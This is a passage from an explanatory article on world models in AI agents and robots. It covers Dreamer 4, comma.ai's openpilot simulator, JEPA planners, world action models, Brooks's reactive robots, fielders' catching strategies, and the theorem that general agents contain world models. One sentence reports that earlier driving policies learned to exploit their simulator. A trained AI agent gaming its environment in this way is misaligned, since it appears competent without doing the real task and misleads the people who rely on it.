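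The researchers gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks leading to diamonds, so it didn't have to work out the long-range steps itself, such as getting an iron pickaxe first. Its model's memory also covers only 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the predicted inventory sometimes change for no reason. Still, a person playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model tested.

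Most of the world's video has no record of anyone's actions, so the method could spread further if it needed few such records. When Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 all the video but only 100 hours of the matching mouse and keyboard records, its predictions still got 85% of the benefit of the full records, by one measure of image accuracy.

### A driving policy trained in a learned simulator

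The clearest case outside games and laboratories is openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. Version 0.11 came out on 17 March 2026, according to *comma.ai openpilot*, a profile of the system. The company's announcement, *openpilot 0.11*, describes this version as the first real-world robotics agent shipped to users after training entirely in a learned simulation.

The company trained a world model on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. Given recent frames and a steering or acceleration command, the model generates the next frames. It also receives some information about where the car should end up, which lets it suggest how to get there. A much smaller network, the driving policy, drives inside this simulation and learns to copy the suggestions. Unlike Dreamer, which learns from reward, the policy learns by imitation. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed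 Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out that agents trained in this general way are reactive once on the road. They respond to what they currently observe and no longer use the world model.

Like Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, comma.ai's earlier policies learned to exploit their simulator, although engineers had written comma.ai's simulator by hand. The company expects a policy to stop exploiting a learned simulator as long as the policy is the smaller of the two, but this is an optimistic, unproven rule of thumb. The old simulator could also represent only small changes of speed, and policies trained in it didn't reliably settle at a sensible speed on the highway. In its announcement, the company reports that the new simulator does better and that users now prefer the mode in which the network controls speed. It supports these claims with demonstrations and usage data, but rates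 of accidents or driver interventions would be stronger evidence.

### Planning towards a picture

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed that agents should plan with a world model while they act. He also argued that the model shouldn't try to predict every pixel. In a video of a ball rolling across a lawn, the ball's path is predictable and useful to know, unlike the exact position of each blade of grass. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore compresses images into latent states and learns to predict only those. Unlike early versions of Dreamer, it doesn't have to reconstruct the image. Live Science reports that LeCun has raised more than $1 billion for a start-up, AMI Labs, to build world models on this principle.

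Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tried the idea on robot arms. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, and then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, with a record of how the arm moved. The recordings included failures and came with no rewards. To give the robot a goal, someone shows it a picture of the desired result. The robot looks for the actions a that minimise

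distance = ‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖

where ẑ(a) is the latent state that the model predicts after those actions and z_goal is the latent state of the picture. It tries 800 random candidates, keeps the ones that end closest to the goal, draws new candidates similar to those, and repeats this ten times. It then carries out the first action, takes a new image, and plans again.

The arms were in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. In ten trials of each task per laboratory, the robot picked up a cup 65% of the time and a box 25% of the time. It picked up a cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot policy that imitates recorded actions, succeeded in between 0% and 15% of trials on the same four tasks.

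The robot needed 16 seconds to choose each action, and the researchers had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also supplied two intermediate pictures, one showing the object in the gripper and the other showing it near its destination. In the trials with reported planning times, the robot looked only one action ahead, so people had done much of the long-range planning.

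The successor, RoboJEPA, works from a single picture of the final result. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained it on almost 6,700 hours of activity from 12 kinds of robot. They compared it with two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The table gives success rates on a real arm:

| Task | RoboJEPA (largest version) | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
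|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 22% | 5% |
| Lift it | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 27% | 40% | 53% |

The planner did better on the simpler tasks and worse on the longest one. Zholus and colleagues treat the other two models as reference points rather than direct comparisons, because those models received words instead of a picture. The word "lift" is also rare in those models' training data, which may explain the score of zero. A picture avoids that problem, but someone has to arrange the scene and photograph it first.

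Larger versions of RoboJEPA predicted better and usually planned better. In simulation, only versions trained with at least about 10²² arithmetic operations could push an object towards a target. However, the fitted curve suggests that prediction error is already close to the lowest that the current data and training method allow, so increasing the model's size alone may not improve it much. Longer tasks may need a different design. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a layered JEPA whose upper levels predict over longer periods and set sub-goals for the lower levels, replacing the sub-goal pictures that people supplied to V-JEPA 2.

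### Video generators and agents that act

Yunzhu Li, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Live Science that Sora, the OpenAI video generator that the company had called a "world simulator", isn't a true world model because it can't compare one action with another. Such a generator is little help to an agent that has to choose between actions.

Tests with agents support the distinction. *World-in-World* (2025) ranked models by how well agents performed when using them, and found that success depended more on whether the video followed the actions the model received than on how attractive it looked. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Engineers can convert a generator by training it further on recordings of actions, but that may not be enough. When Assran and colleagues converted NVIDIA's generator Cosmos and used it to plan, it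 took four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task.

A newer type of robot controller, the world action model, generates future video and the robot's movements together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built one called DreamZero from a video generator and about 500 hours of robot recordings. In unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects, it completed 62.2% of the steps of tasks it had trained on, compared with 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model. On ten tasks missing from its robot recordings, such as untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. The vision-language-action models had trained on thousands more hours of robot data, which makes the gap more impressive. But because DreamZero started from a large video generator, the result doesn't separate the benefit of predicting the future from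 that of training on so much video.

Does the robot need to predict while it acts, or only while it learns? *Fast-WAM* (2026) argued that most of the benefit may come during training, and removed the prediction from the finished controller to make it faster. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, then compared the two designs in simulation, using the same network, data and amount of training:

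| Test | Predicts while acting | Predicts only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed lighting, cameras, layouts and so on | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Familiar tasks, with only 10 demonstrations of each | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, after training on video of them without actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

The prediction made a large difference on new tasks but almost none on familiar ones, which explains why *Fast-WAM* could drop it with little loss in performance.

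However, these controllers seem to need only the internal activity with which the network begins to predict the future, not a finished picture of it. They build each predicted video from random noise over several rounds. When Zhou and colleagues stopped this process after the first round, the future frames were still pure noise, but the controllers kept almost all of the benefit. The controllers also don't compare one future with another, so they aren't planning in the usual sense.

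Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested whether such a comparison would help. At each of 48 decision points in a simulated kitchen, they had a world action model propose 16 actions, each with a picture of its predicted result, and then ran all 16. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, while always choosing the action that turned out best would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. Methods that chose using the predicted pictures or the model's own estimate of value recovered little of that difference. At 42 of the 48 points, the choice made no difference because all 16 actions succeeded or all 16 failed. At the other six, the selection methods often chose actions that failed.

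### Which of the claimed advantages researchers have measured

Supporters claim that an explicit world model reduces an agent's trial and error, transfers to new goals, and lets people inspect a plan before the agent carries it out.

The first claim has the best evidence. Dreamer 4 needed no trial and error in the game itself, and in 2022 an earlier Dreamer taught a real four-legged robot to walk in about an hour. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made a more controlled comparison. It trained a planner with a learned model and five model-free methods on the same recordings of a dot moving between two rooms. With only a few thousand recorded steps, the planner did best, reaching its goal almost half the time. With 3 million steps of good data, it came last, at 79.6%, while the others scored between 86% and 100%. A model is therefore most useful when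 experience is scarce.

In the same study, only the planner reliably found its way through new mazes after training on as few as five layouts. The researchers also gave it a new task, escaping from a pursuer, by having it maximise the distance it had previously minimised. It escaped more often than HILP, the only model-free method that could attempt the task. This is the benefit of predicting the results of actions separately from judging how good those results are. But HILP was much better at combining fragments of experience. When no recorded path went through the door between the two rooms, HILP still reached the other room every time, while the planner did so in 34.4% of trials. Planning was also about 100 times slower, and Sobal and colleagues caution that their mazes are far simpler than a robot's surroundings.

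There is some evidence of transfer in more complicated settings. *DreamFormer* (2026) reports that an agent trained in imagination completed an average of 1.30 tasks in a chain of five in a simulated environment it had never seen, while a policy that imitated demonstrations completed 0.67. The agent trained in imagination therefore completed almost twice as many tasks, but still only about a quarter of the chain.

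Whether people can usefully inspect a plan depends on the type of agent. A trained Dreamer policy has no plan to inspect. A JEPA planner has one, but it consists of lists of numbers that nobody can read. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate network to turn RoboJEPA's predictions into video, but that network has to invent some of the motion between predicted frames, so the video includes motion the planner did not predict. DreamZero's predicted video is easier to use. The agent's movements follow the video closely, and most of its failures begin with a mistake in the video, which an observer could in principle notice. However, the agent produces a new batch of movements about seven times a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each batch.

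Checking a whole policy in advance is more practical. *ProWorld* (2026) ran robot policies inside a world model and compared their success rates there with those on real robots. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, the two rates were closely correlated (r = 0.95). However, the model overestimated the success of bad policies. By the fitted line, a policy that always fails on the real robot would appear to succeed about 10% of the time.

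## The view that goals can be pursued without an internal model

An agent that can look at the world may have little need to predict it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) that the world can serve as its own best model. It is always up to date and contains every detail, and the agent doesn't have to build or store it. Many robots of the time turned camera images into a description of the room, worked out a plan from the description, and then moved. If someone shifted a chair in the meantime, the plan was wrong. Brooks wanted robots to sense the chair as they moved rather than rely on a stored description.

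In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a critical reply in the same journal, Kirsh (1991) describes the proposal as exchanging representation for control. A creature that knows where to look, when to look, and which of its skills to use can come close to behaving rationally without reasoning about the future.

### A robot built in layers

Allen, one of Brooks's first robots, used a ring of sonar sensors to measure the distance to nearby objects. Brooks built its controller in three layers and got each one working before he added the next. The bottom layer steered Allen away from anything close and stopped it if something was straight ahead. The second made Allen wander by picking a new random direction about every ten seconds. The third looked for a distant open place and steered Allen toward it, overriding the random directions.

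Suppose Allen is heading for the far end of a corridor and a person steps in front of it. The bottom layer turns it aside. Once the person has gone, the third layer detects that Allen is off course and steers it back. An onlooker would see Allen go around someone to get where it was going, but Allen has no map of the corridor, and no part of it predicted where the person would walk or compared routes.

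The parts of such a robot can also coordinate through what they sense in the world. Kirsh describes a can-collecting robot whose hand takes over as soon as the view stops moving and a streak of red appears. The part that drives the wheels doesn't have to signal that the robot has arrived, because the hand's controller can sense it.

Allen keeps some information, such as its heading. A 2020 retrospective with the same title as Brooks's paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later remark that critics often thought he rejected representation altogether. Brooks objected to the central, symbolic description of the world that a planner would consult. Allen may represent a little of its present situation, but it has no mechanism for predicting the next state.

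Whether Allen pursues goals depends on the definition. Dolan and Dayan count behaviour as goal-directed only if it changes when its outcome loses value, and Allen would keep heading for distant places however little it gained from them. Kirsh describes adding simple internal gauges of hunger and thirst, so that the robot chooses from whatever is in front of it according to which need is stronger. Such a robot would pass over food when full. But this works only for food it can sense, whereas the rats in the devaluation experiments pressed less for pellets that weren't there.

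### Running to catch a ball

People may do without prediction even in tasks that seem to require it, such as running to catch a high ball. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder could do this without working out where the ball would land.

Suppose someone hits a ball from eye level. It travels horizontally at 10 metres per second and stays up for 4 seconds, so it lands 40 metres away. A fielder watching it has to look up at an angle whose tangent is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. The table gives that tangent for three fielders who stand still, ignoring air resistance and rounding gravity to 10 metres per second squared:

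| Seconds after the hit | Ball will land 5 m in front of the fielder | Ball will land on the fielder | Ball will land 5 m behind the fielder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

For a fielder in the right place, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation rises by 0.5 every second. The rise slows down if the fielder is too far back and speeds up if the fielder is too far forward. A fielder can therefore keep the rise steady by running forwards when it slows and backwards when it speeds up. A steadily rising tangent is still positive when the ball comes down to eye level. Because the ball's height is then zero, the tangent can be positive only if its distance is also zero, which means the ball has reached the fielder. Researchers call this rule optical acceleration cancellation.

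McLeod, Reed and Dienes, in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching* (2006), explain that any run that keeps the fielder's angle of gaze rising but never lets it reach the vertical will lead to the ball, even when air resistance affects its flight. The fielder doesn't need to calculate a tangent or run at a constant speed. For balls hit to one side, they add a second rule based on how fast the fielder has to turn to keep watching the ball. A turn to the left means the ball is going left, so the fielder should run left.

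They tested the theory partly by reanalysing 200 catches by five cricketers. A machine threw every ball along the same path, so a fielder could have learned where it would fall, run there and waited. Fielders who learned to do this would have been moving more slowly just before their later catches than before their early ones. Their speed just before the catch averaged 1.45 metres per second over each fielder's first 12 catches and 1.62 over the last 12, which is not a statistically significant difference.

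A fielder who predicts where an ordinary ball will land may run along much the same path as one who simply moves to cancel the ball's optical acceleration. To distinguish these strategies, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren asked 12 university baseball and softball players to chase balls in virtual reality. Some of the balls followed physically impossible paths, which made knowledge of ordinary physics a poor guide to where they would land. According to Brown University (2010), the players kept running forwards or backwards to cancel the optical acceleration, and Warren concluded that fielders don't need to compute a landing point.

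### Evidence that fielders also predict

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, changed gravity instead. Eleven people ran to intercept a virtual football under normal gravity and under gravity 10% weaker or stronger. The researchers compared Chapman's rule, extended to cover sideways movement, with a model that keeps revising a prediction of where and when the ball will land. The model's first estimate of the flight time is

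T = 2sγ̇ / gθ

Here, s is the ball's real size, θ is its apparent size, γ̇ is the rate at which the fielder's gaze rises, and g is gravity. A fielder who knows the ball's real size can use its apparent size to judge how far away it is. That distance and the rate at which the gaze rises together give the ball's upward speed, and gravity then determines how long the ball takes to come down. A fielder who assumes gravity is weaker than it is will expect the ball to stay up longer than it does.

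Changing gravity altered people's paths, and the predictive model reproduced this change, but the rule did not, even with extra adjustable terms. The model fitted best when it combined the simulated gravity, which people could pick up from the ball's motion, with a 19% weight on Earth's normal gravity. The rule was still a good approximation, accounting for 94% to 96% of the variation in running speed, compared with 98% for the predictive model.

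Aguado and López-Moliner say that the two accounts are nearly indistinguishable when gravity is normal, so earlier support for the rule doesn't count against their model. This argument is less convincing for the impossible flights in the Brown experiment, because their model assumes that the ball follows a parabola.

Prediction becomes more important when the fielder can't see the ball. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* describes an experiment in which simulated fly balls sometimes disappeared before landing. People relied mostly on prediction to intercept the hidden balls. When the simulation altered gravity and they had no experience of the change, they made the errors expected of someone who assumed normal gravity. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people don't use optical acceleration cancellation to judge whether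 they can catch a ball, so that rule also doesn't explain how a fielder decides whether to chase one.

Another argument for prediction is that people respond to what they see after a delay. Márquez and Treviño (2026), in *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, a review mostly about hand movements, note that this delay is often 150 to 250 milliseconds. They argue that purely reactive control isn't enough because the target has moved by the time the person responds. Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, disagrees in the case of reaching for an object. Bingham's models guide the hand using visual information about time instead of distance, and they remain stable despite the delay without predicting the result of each movement. Delay alone therefore doesn't prove that people have an internal model.

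Running paths can't show whether a catcher uses an internal model either. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) simulated a catcher that has a model of the ball's flight and replans its run at every step. When it had time to keep watching the ball, its behaviour matched all four main catching rules in the literature, including Chapman's. When its model was too unreliable to predict far ahead, the best plan was to react to what it saw. It relied more on prediction when uncertainty was low and its reaction delay took up much of the available time. When the ball was too fast to catch while running backwards, the simulated catcher turned away and sprinted, much as the baseball player Willie Mays did in a famous 1954 catch.

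A fielder who appears to follow a simple rule might therefore be using a model, even though the rule does not need one. The rule is enough for many balls that stay in view, but evidence from the gravity experiments and from hidden balls suggests that people also use some prediction when it helps.

### When a model is a detour

A fielder would have to allow for air resistance, wind and spin to predict accurately where a real ball will land. According to Belousov and colleagues, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argue that the world is too complicated for people to model precisely enough. They think a few simple features that reliably lead to success are more useful.

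The same argument applies well beyond sport. A model used for planning has to represent accurately whatever affects the outcome, while a policy only has to select the right action. Someone crossing a busy station would find it very hard to predict where everybody will be in ten seconds, yet can easily step aside when a person comes close. If modelling a messy world is harder than acting well in it, then an agent that learns a model first solves a harder problem than it needs to, and any mistakes in the model can make its choice of action worse.

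Kirsh gives the example of a robot that finds doors by looking for two opposite corners. Recognition takes little computation because the robot ignores nearly everything else its camera shows. This works well as long as the robot stays upright and the doors are of the same kind, but it may fail if either changes.

How useful an internal model is also depends on how many goals the agent has. A robot that only loads one dishwasher has little use for a general understanding of dishes. A robot that does a hundred jobs in the same kitchen could use one model for all of them, whereas if it had a separately trained policy for each job, each policy would have to learn how to handle fragile plates. A goal-conditioned policy avoids some of this repetition by sharing what it learns between jobs, which reduces the model's advantage.

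Somebody also has to discover which features are enough. Brooks's robots relied on their designer to do this, by anticipating the situations a robot would meet and building in suitable responses. Kirsh suspects that a designer who did this for a sufficiently resourceful robot would have done the robot's conceptual thinking in advance.

### Policies that go straight from observation to action

Designing layers by hand becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so most direct policies are now large neural networks that learn from examples. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used one network to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) started from a network trained on images and text and learned to output robot movements in the same way as words. π0 (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, added a component for producing smooth, rapid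 movements and could fold laundry.

Vision-language-action models such as RT-2 and π0 learn what movements to make mainly by copying recorded demonstrations. *LaLa-World* (2026) points out that RT-2 and later models such as OpenVLA and π0.5 predict only actions, whereas a person about to move a cup can also imagine where it will end up.

Part of these policies' skill comes from the foresight of the people who recorded the demonstrations. Someone who guides the robot's arm slowly because the cup is full has predicted a spill. The policy can copy the slow movement without predicting anything. But it may then have learned only to associate full cups with slow movements, which could be too little for it to handle an open bag of flour.

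*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026), which favours adding prediction, makes a similar criticism that policies trained only on actions tend to rely on how the scene looks now instead of how it will change. A possible reason, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), is that a policy's starting network has learned about objects and language from images and text, but only the robot's actions teach it about physics. World action models have the opposite weakness, because training on video teaches them how scenes change but not how to follow language.

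The best direct policies can nevertheless perform tasks they were not trained on. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which announced a model released that April, reports that the model can follow instructions for new tasks by recombining skills it learned in others. The model used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry recordings.

That is impressive evidence for the direct approach, but π0.7 also uses prediction. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that a second, lightweight world model generates images of what the next step should achieve, which the policy works towards. V-JEPA 2 needed people to supply such images.

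Recent robot controllers differ in how much they predict and when:

| What the controller predicts besides its movements | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | RT-2, OpenVLA, π0.5 |
| Future images, during training only | Fast-WAM, SelfWAM |
| A picture of the next step's result, made by a separate model | π0.7 |
| Future video, generated together with the movements | DreamZero |
| Future states that it can use to judge possible movements | Cosmos Policy, τ0-WM |

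*SelfWAM* (2026) describes τ0-WM as using predicted futures to evaluate and refine possible movements while the robot works. During training, SelfWAM learns to predict how the robot's own movements will change its camera view. The finished controller omits this prediction to stay fast.

*Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (2026) argues against generating video while the robot works, because doing so takes a lot of computation and errors in the video can lead to wrong movements. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) holds that the main design choice is now which information about the future to learn, how to connect it to actions, and whether to generate it while the robot acts. Zhou and colleagues' comparison suggests that predicting while acting is worthwhile mainly when the task or setting is unfamiliar.

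A controller that makes no explicit predictions may still have an implicit world model. Researchers have found signs of planning inside a network trained by a model-free method, and a 2025 theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an agent competent at many goals must have a world model. The success of such a controller therefore shows that engineers didn't have to build a world model into it, but not that it works without one.

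### Things that can't be sensed

Kirsh accepts that sensing is enough when the scene contains all the information needed to choose the next move. In a jigsaw puzzle, a piece either fits or it doesn't, and placing it correctly never makes the rest of the puzzle harder, so the player doesn't have to look ahead.

Pouring and stirring tea may need only sensing, but a host making tea for guests also has to put out enough cups for people in another room, and stack the tray so that it will stay steady on the way there. An agent can't see the absent guests or a wobble that hasn't happened yet. Kirsh makes the same point about a robot with gauges for hunger and thirst. Offered a choice between an unappetising breakfast and a voucher for a five-course lunch, the robot would find nothing in the voucher to satisfy its hunger, because the voucher is valuable only for the lunch it will lead to.

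An agent may also need to consider how someone would have reacted to a different action, because how well an action works may depend on how that person interprets it. No sensor can detect a reaction to an action the agent didn't take. Kirsh thinks agents need concepts to deal with such cases and to use advice. For example, someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs will expect to see a person on crutches and can recognise the friend from further away.

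A defender of Brooks can reply that memory, tools and marks in the world often let an agent act on things it can't currently perceive, without an internal model of them. A robot that saw four guests a minute ago can store the number four. A person who writes "milk" on a list when the carton is empty, and later buys whatever is on the list, doesn't have to imagine tomorrow's breakfast. Someone who sets an alarm for an appointment can simply respond when it sounds. Kirsh himself notes that people leave markers to show where they have been, and that animals can do the same with scent.

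The reply works well for absent things, since a record of the guests describes the present state of the house and involves no prediction. It works less well for future events. Kirsh observes that a creature can prepare for later events if it remembers that one thing follows another, but such a memory is already a small world model. Lists and alarms store the information outside the head, but someone had to foresee the need for them, at least until using them became a habit.

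Marks are least helpful with hypothetical outcomes, because they can record only what has happened or what somebody has already thought of. An agent can sometimes try an action instead of imagining its result. A jigsaw player who isn't sure about a piece can try it, and a fielder who starts in the wrong direction can turn around. Craik's engineer couldn't test a bridge this way by sending a train over it. Prediction is most valuable when a mistake would be irreversible and there is no earlier case to copy.

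Kirsh's argument doesn't establish that every intelligent agent needs a simulator. He was defending the role of concepts, and he says that people can recall similar cases, take advice and leave themselves reminders without using a detailed world model. An agent with a good memory and helpful advisers could achieve a lot by these means, provided that one of the advisers had foreseen any danger it faced.

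## The view that competence at many goals already implies a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must have learned a world model if it succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals. Their proof gives a procedure for recovering that model. An observer gives the agent a series of goals, notes its first action for each, and calculates from those choices how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The proof applies regardless of how the agent works inside or how it was trained, so it covers agents trained only on reward as well as those with an explicit world model. However, it requires strong assumptions about the environment and about what the agent can achieve.

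### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent always observes which state it is in. The transition probabilities never change. Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, so no mistake traps the agent permanently. A kitchen doesn't fit this description, but a small board game that restarts after each round could.

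A basic goal is a set of acceptable states, sometimes combined with actions, which the agent must reach now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals can be ordered into a sequence, and the number of basic goals in the sequence is the goal depth, n. A goal can also include alternative sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal has two sequences, each of depth 3.

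The agent is goal-conditioned, and it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. A single number, the failure rate δ (delta), measures its competence and is a form of regret. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

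Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an approximation of the transition function P(s' | s, a), so the theorem is about predicting the next state, not just representing the present one.

### Turning a choice into a probability

Suppose a robot stands in front of a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. The robot succeeds if it turns left first and the door then opens at most six times in ten pushes, or if it turns right first and the door then opens more than six times.

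The robot has to return to the door after each push, but it has no deadline and can always get there eventually. Once it has turned left or right, it can't improve the odds by pushing more skilfully, because each push opens the door with probability 0.7. Its first turn is therefore a bet on how often the door will open. The observer repeats the question with other numbers in place of six:

| r | Chance of at most r openings in 10 | Chance of more than r | Perfect agent's bet |
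|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

A perfect agent switches from one bet to the other at r = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7. It would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.64 and 0.74, so ten pushes can't narrow the estimate further, but goals with more pushes would.

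The observer only needs to see the robot's first turn and doesn't have to wait for it to push the door. By repeating the questions for every combination of state, action and next state, the observer can recover the whole transition function. Planning uses a world model and a goal to produce a policy, and the observer reverses this process by inferring the world model from the policy and the goals.

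An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but δ limits how far off it can be. With δ = 0.2, a bet must succeed at least 80% as often as the better one. At r = 6 the threshold is 52%, and "at most six" succeeds only 35% of the time, so the agent must still choose the better bet. With δ = 0.5 the threshold falls to about 32%, so the agent may choose the worse bet, and its switch could come at six, seven or eight.

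### How accurate the model must be

The theorem guarantees that the recovered probability, P̂, differs from the true one by no more than

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the goal depth and not the number of pushes. Each push adds two sub-goals, getting to the door to push it and then obtaining the required result, and the first turn adds one more. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. For the door, with P = 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

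| Failure rate δ | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.065 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.065 |

Even a perfect agent may have only a rough model if its goals are shallow. The required accuracy rises with depth, until even an agent that performs badly needs a good model. For example, an agent that achieves goals of depth 1,000 only a tenth as often as possible must have about as accurate a model as a perfect agent limited to depth 100. For agents that are nearly perfect at very deep goals, Richens and colleagues derive a tighter bound on the model's error, which shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n, where n is the depth and δ is the fraction by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible.

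The guarantee is weak for rare events. If pushing the door breaks it one time in a hundred, the error bound at depth 100 is 0.014 even for a perfect agent, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of breakage. The recovered model could therefore assign breakage a probability of zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

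### Agents with only immediate goals

At depth 1 the bound involves division by zero, so it guarantees nothing. This might have been only a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices cannot be used to work out any limits on the transition probabilities.

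This is because the agent only has to know which action is best. If someone who wants coffee right now picks café A over café B, their choice shows only that A is at least as likely to be open. The probabilities could be 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.3 and 0.3. In the proof, every action has the same effect, so every choice is equally good and the probabilities could be anything. We can learn more from the door goals because they compare the door's behaviour with a fixed number of successes.

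### A test in a small random environment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action could lead to at most five next states. They let agents learn from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The mean errors were:

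| Maximum depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth and level of experience. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model from the more experienced agents, because they did well on average. Increasing the goal depth beyond about 100 hardly improved the recovered model, presumably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned.

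However, every agent in the experiment was model-based, meaning that it planned using transition probabilities it had estimated from experience. The procedure didn't have access to those estimates, so its success is good evidence that an observer can extract a model from an agent's choices alone. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would develop one.

### Containing a model and using it

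Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, the agent could be an enormous table that lists a first action for every goal. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from the table, although nothing in it predicts a next state or compares two futures. The proof therefore establishes only an implicit world model, in the weak sense of knowledge that can be recovered from the policy.

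This is still a substantial conclusion, because whoever or whatever fills in the table correctly for goals of great depth must have learned the probabilities or done something equivalent. The theorem covers what learning such a policy requires, but not how the finished agent stores or applies what it learned.

An agent may also know more than its choices show. If it has an excellent model but plans badly, it will fail often and the guarantee will be weak. Researchers who can read the agent's internal activity may find knowledge that this procedure misses, although the procedure works even when they can't.

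The main theorem assumes that the agent is competent, so the recovered probabilities must be close to the true ones. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent instead acts almost perfectly given its own mistaken beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. A robot convinced that the door opens half the time would switch at five. To tell an accurate model from a consistent but false one, an observer has to check how often the agent succeeds as well as what it chooses.

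### Whether the goals are a fair test

The door goal seems more like a test of whether the agent knows that the door opens with probability 0.7 than a practical task. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that this class of goals feels unnatural. If competence includes betting correctly on how often a door will open, it is hardly surprising that a competent agent must know how often it opens. A household robot could do a hundred chores very well but be bad at such bets, and the theorem would not apply to it.

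Richens and colleagues have a partial answer. For each transition, their proof uses only n of the vast number of possible goals, and they expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also work. But even these few goals are complicated. The formal version of the door goal lists all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures in ten pushes as separate alternatives.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The robot now has to choose between making the door open several times in a row and having it stay shut several times in a row. The sticky door stays shut on a single push with probability 0.3, opens three times in a row with probability 0.34, and opens four times in a row with probability 0.24. A perfect agent therefore prefers three openings to one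 failure, but one failure to four openings. These two choices show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72, and they require goals no deeper than 9.

Goals like these are closer to ordinary decisions, such as whether to rely on a machine that has to work three times running. They also generally give better results, because the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. Cifuentes proves this for perfect agents and for deterministic ones with a failure rate below one half. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since someone still has to show that a practical robot is competent at repeated trials of every action in every state, including actions that nobody would want it to repeat.

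### Agents that choose partly at random

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Many trained agents choose partly at random, so an agent might seem able to avoid learning a model by randomizing its choices.

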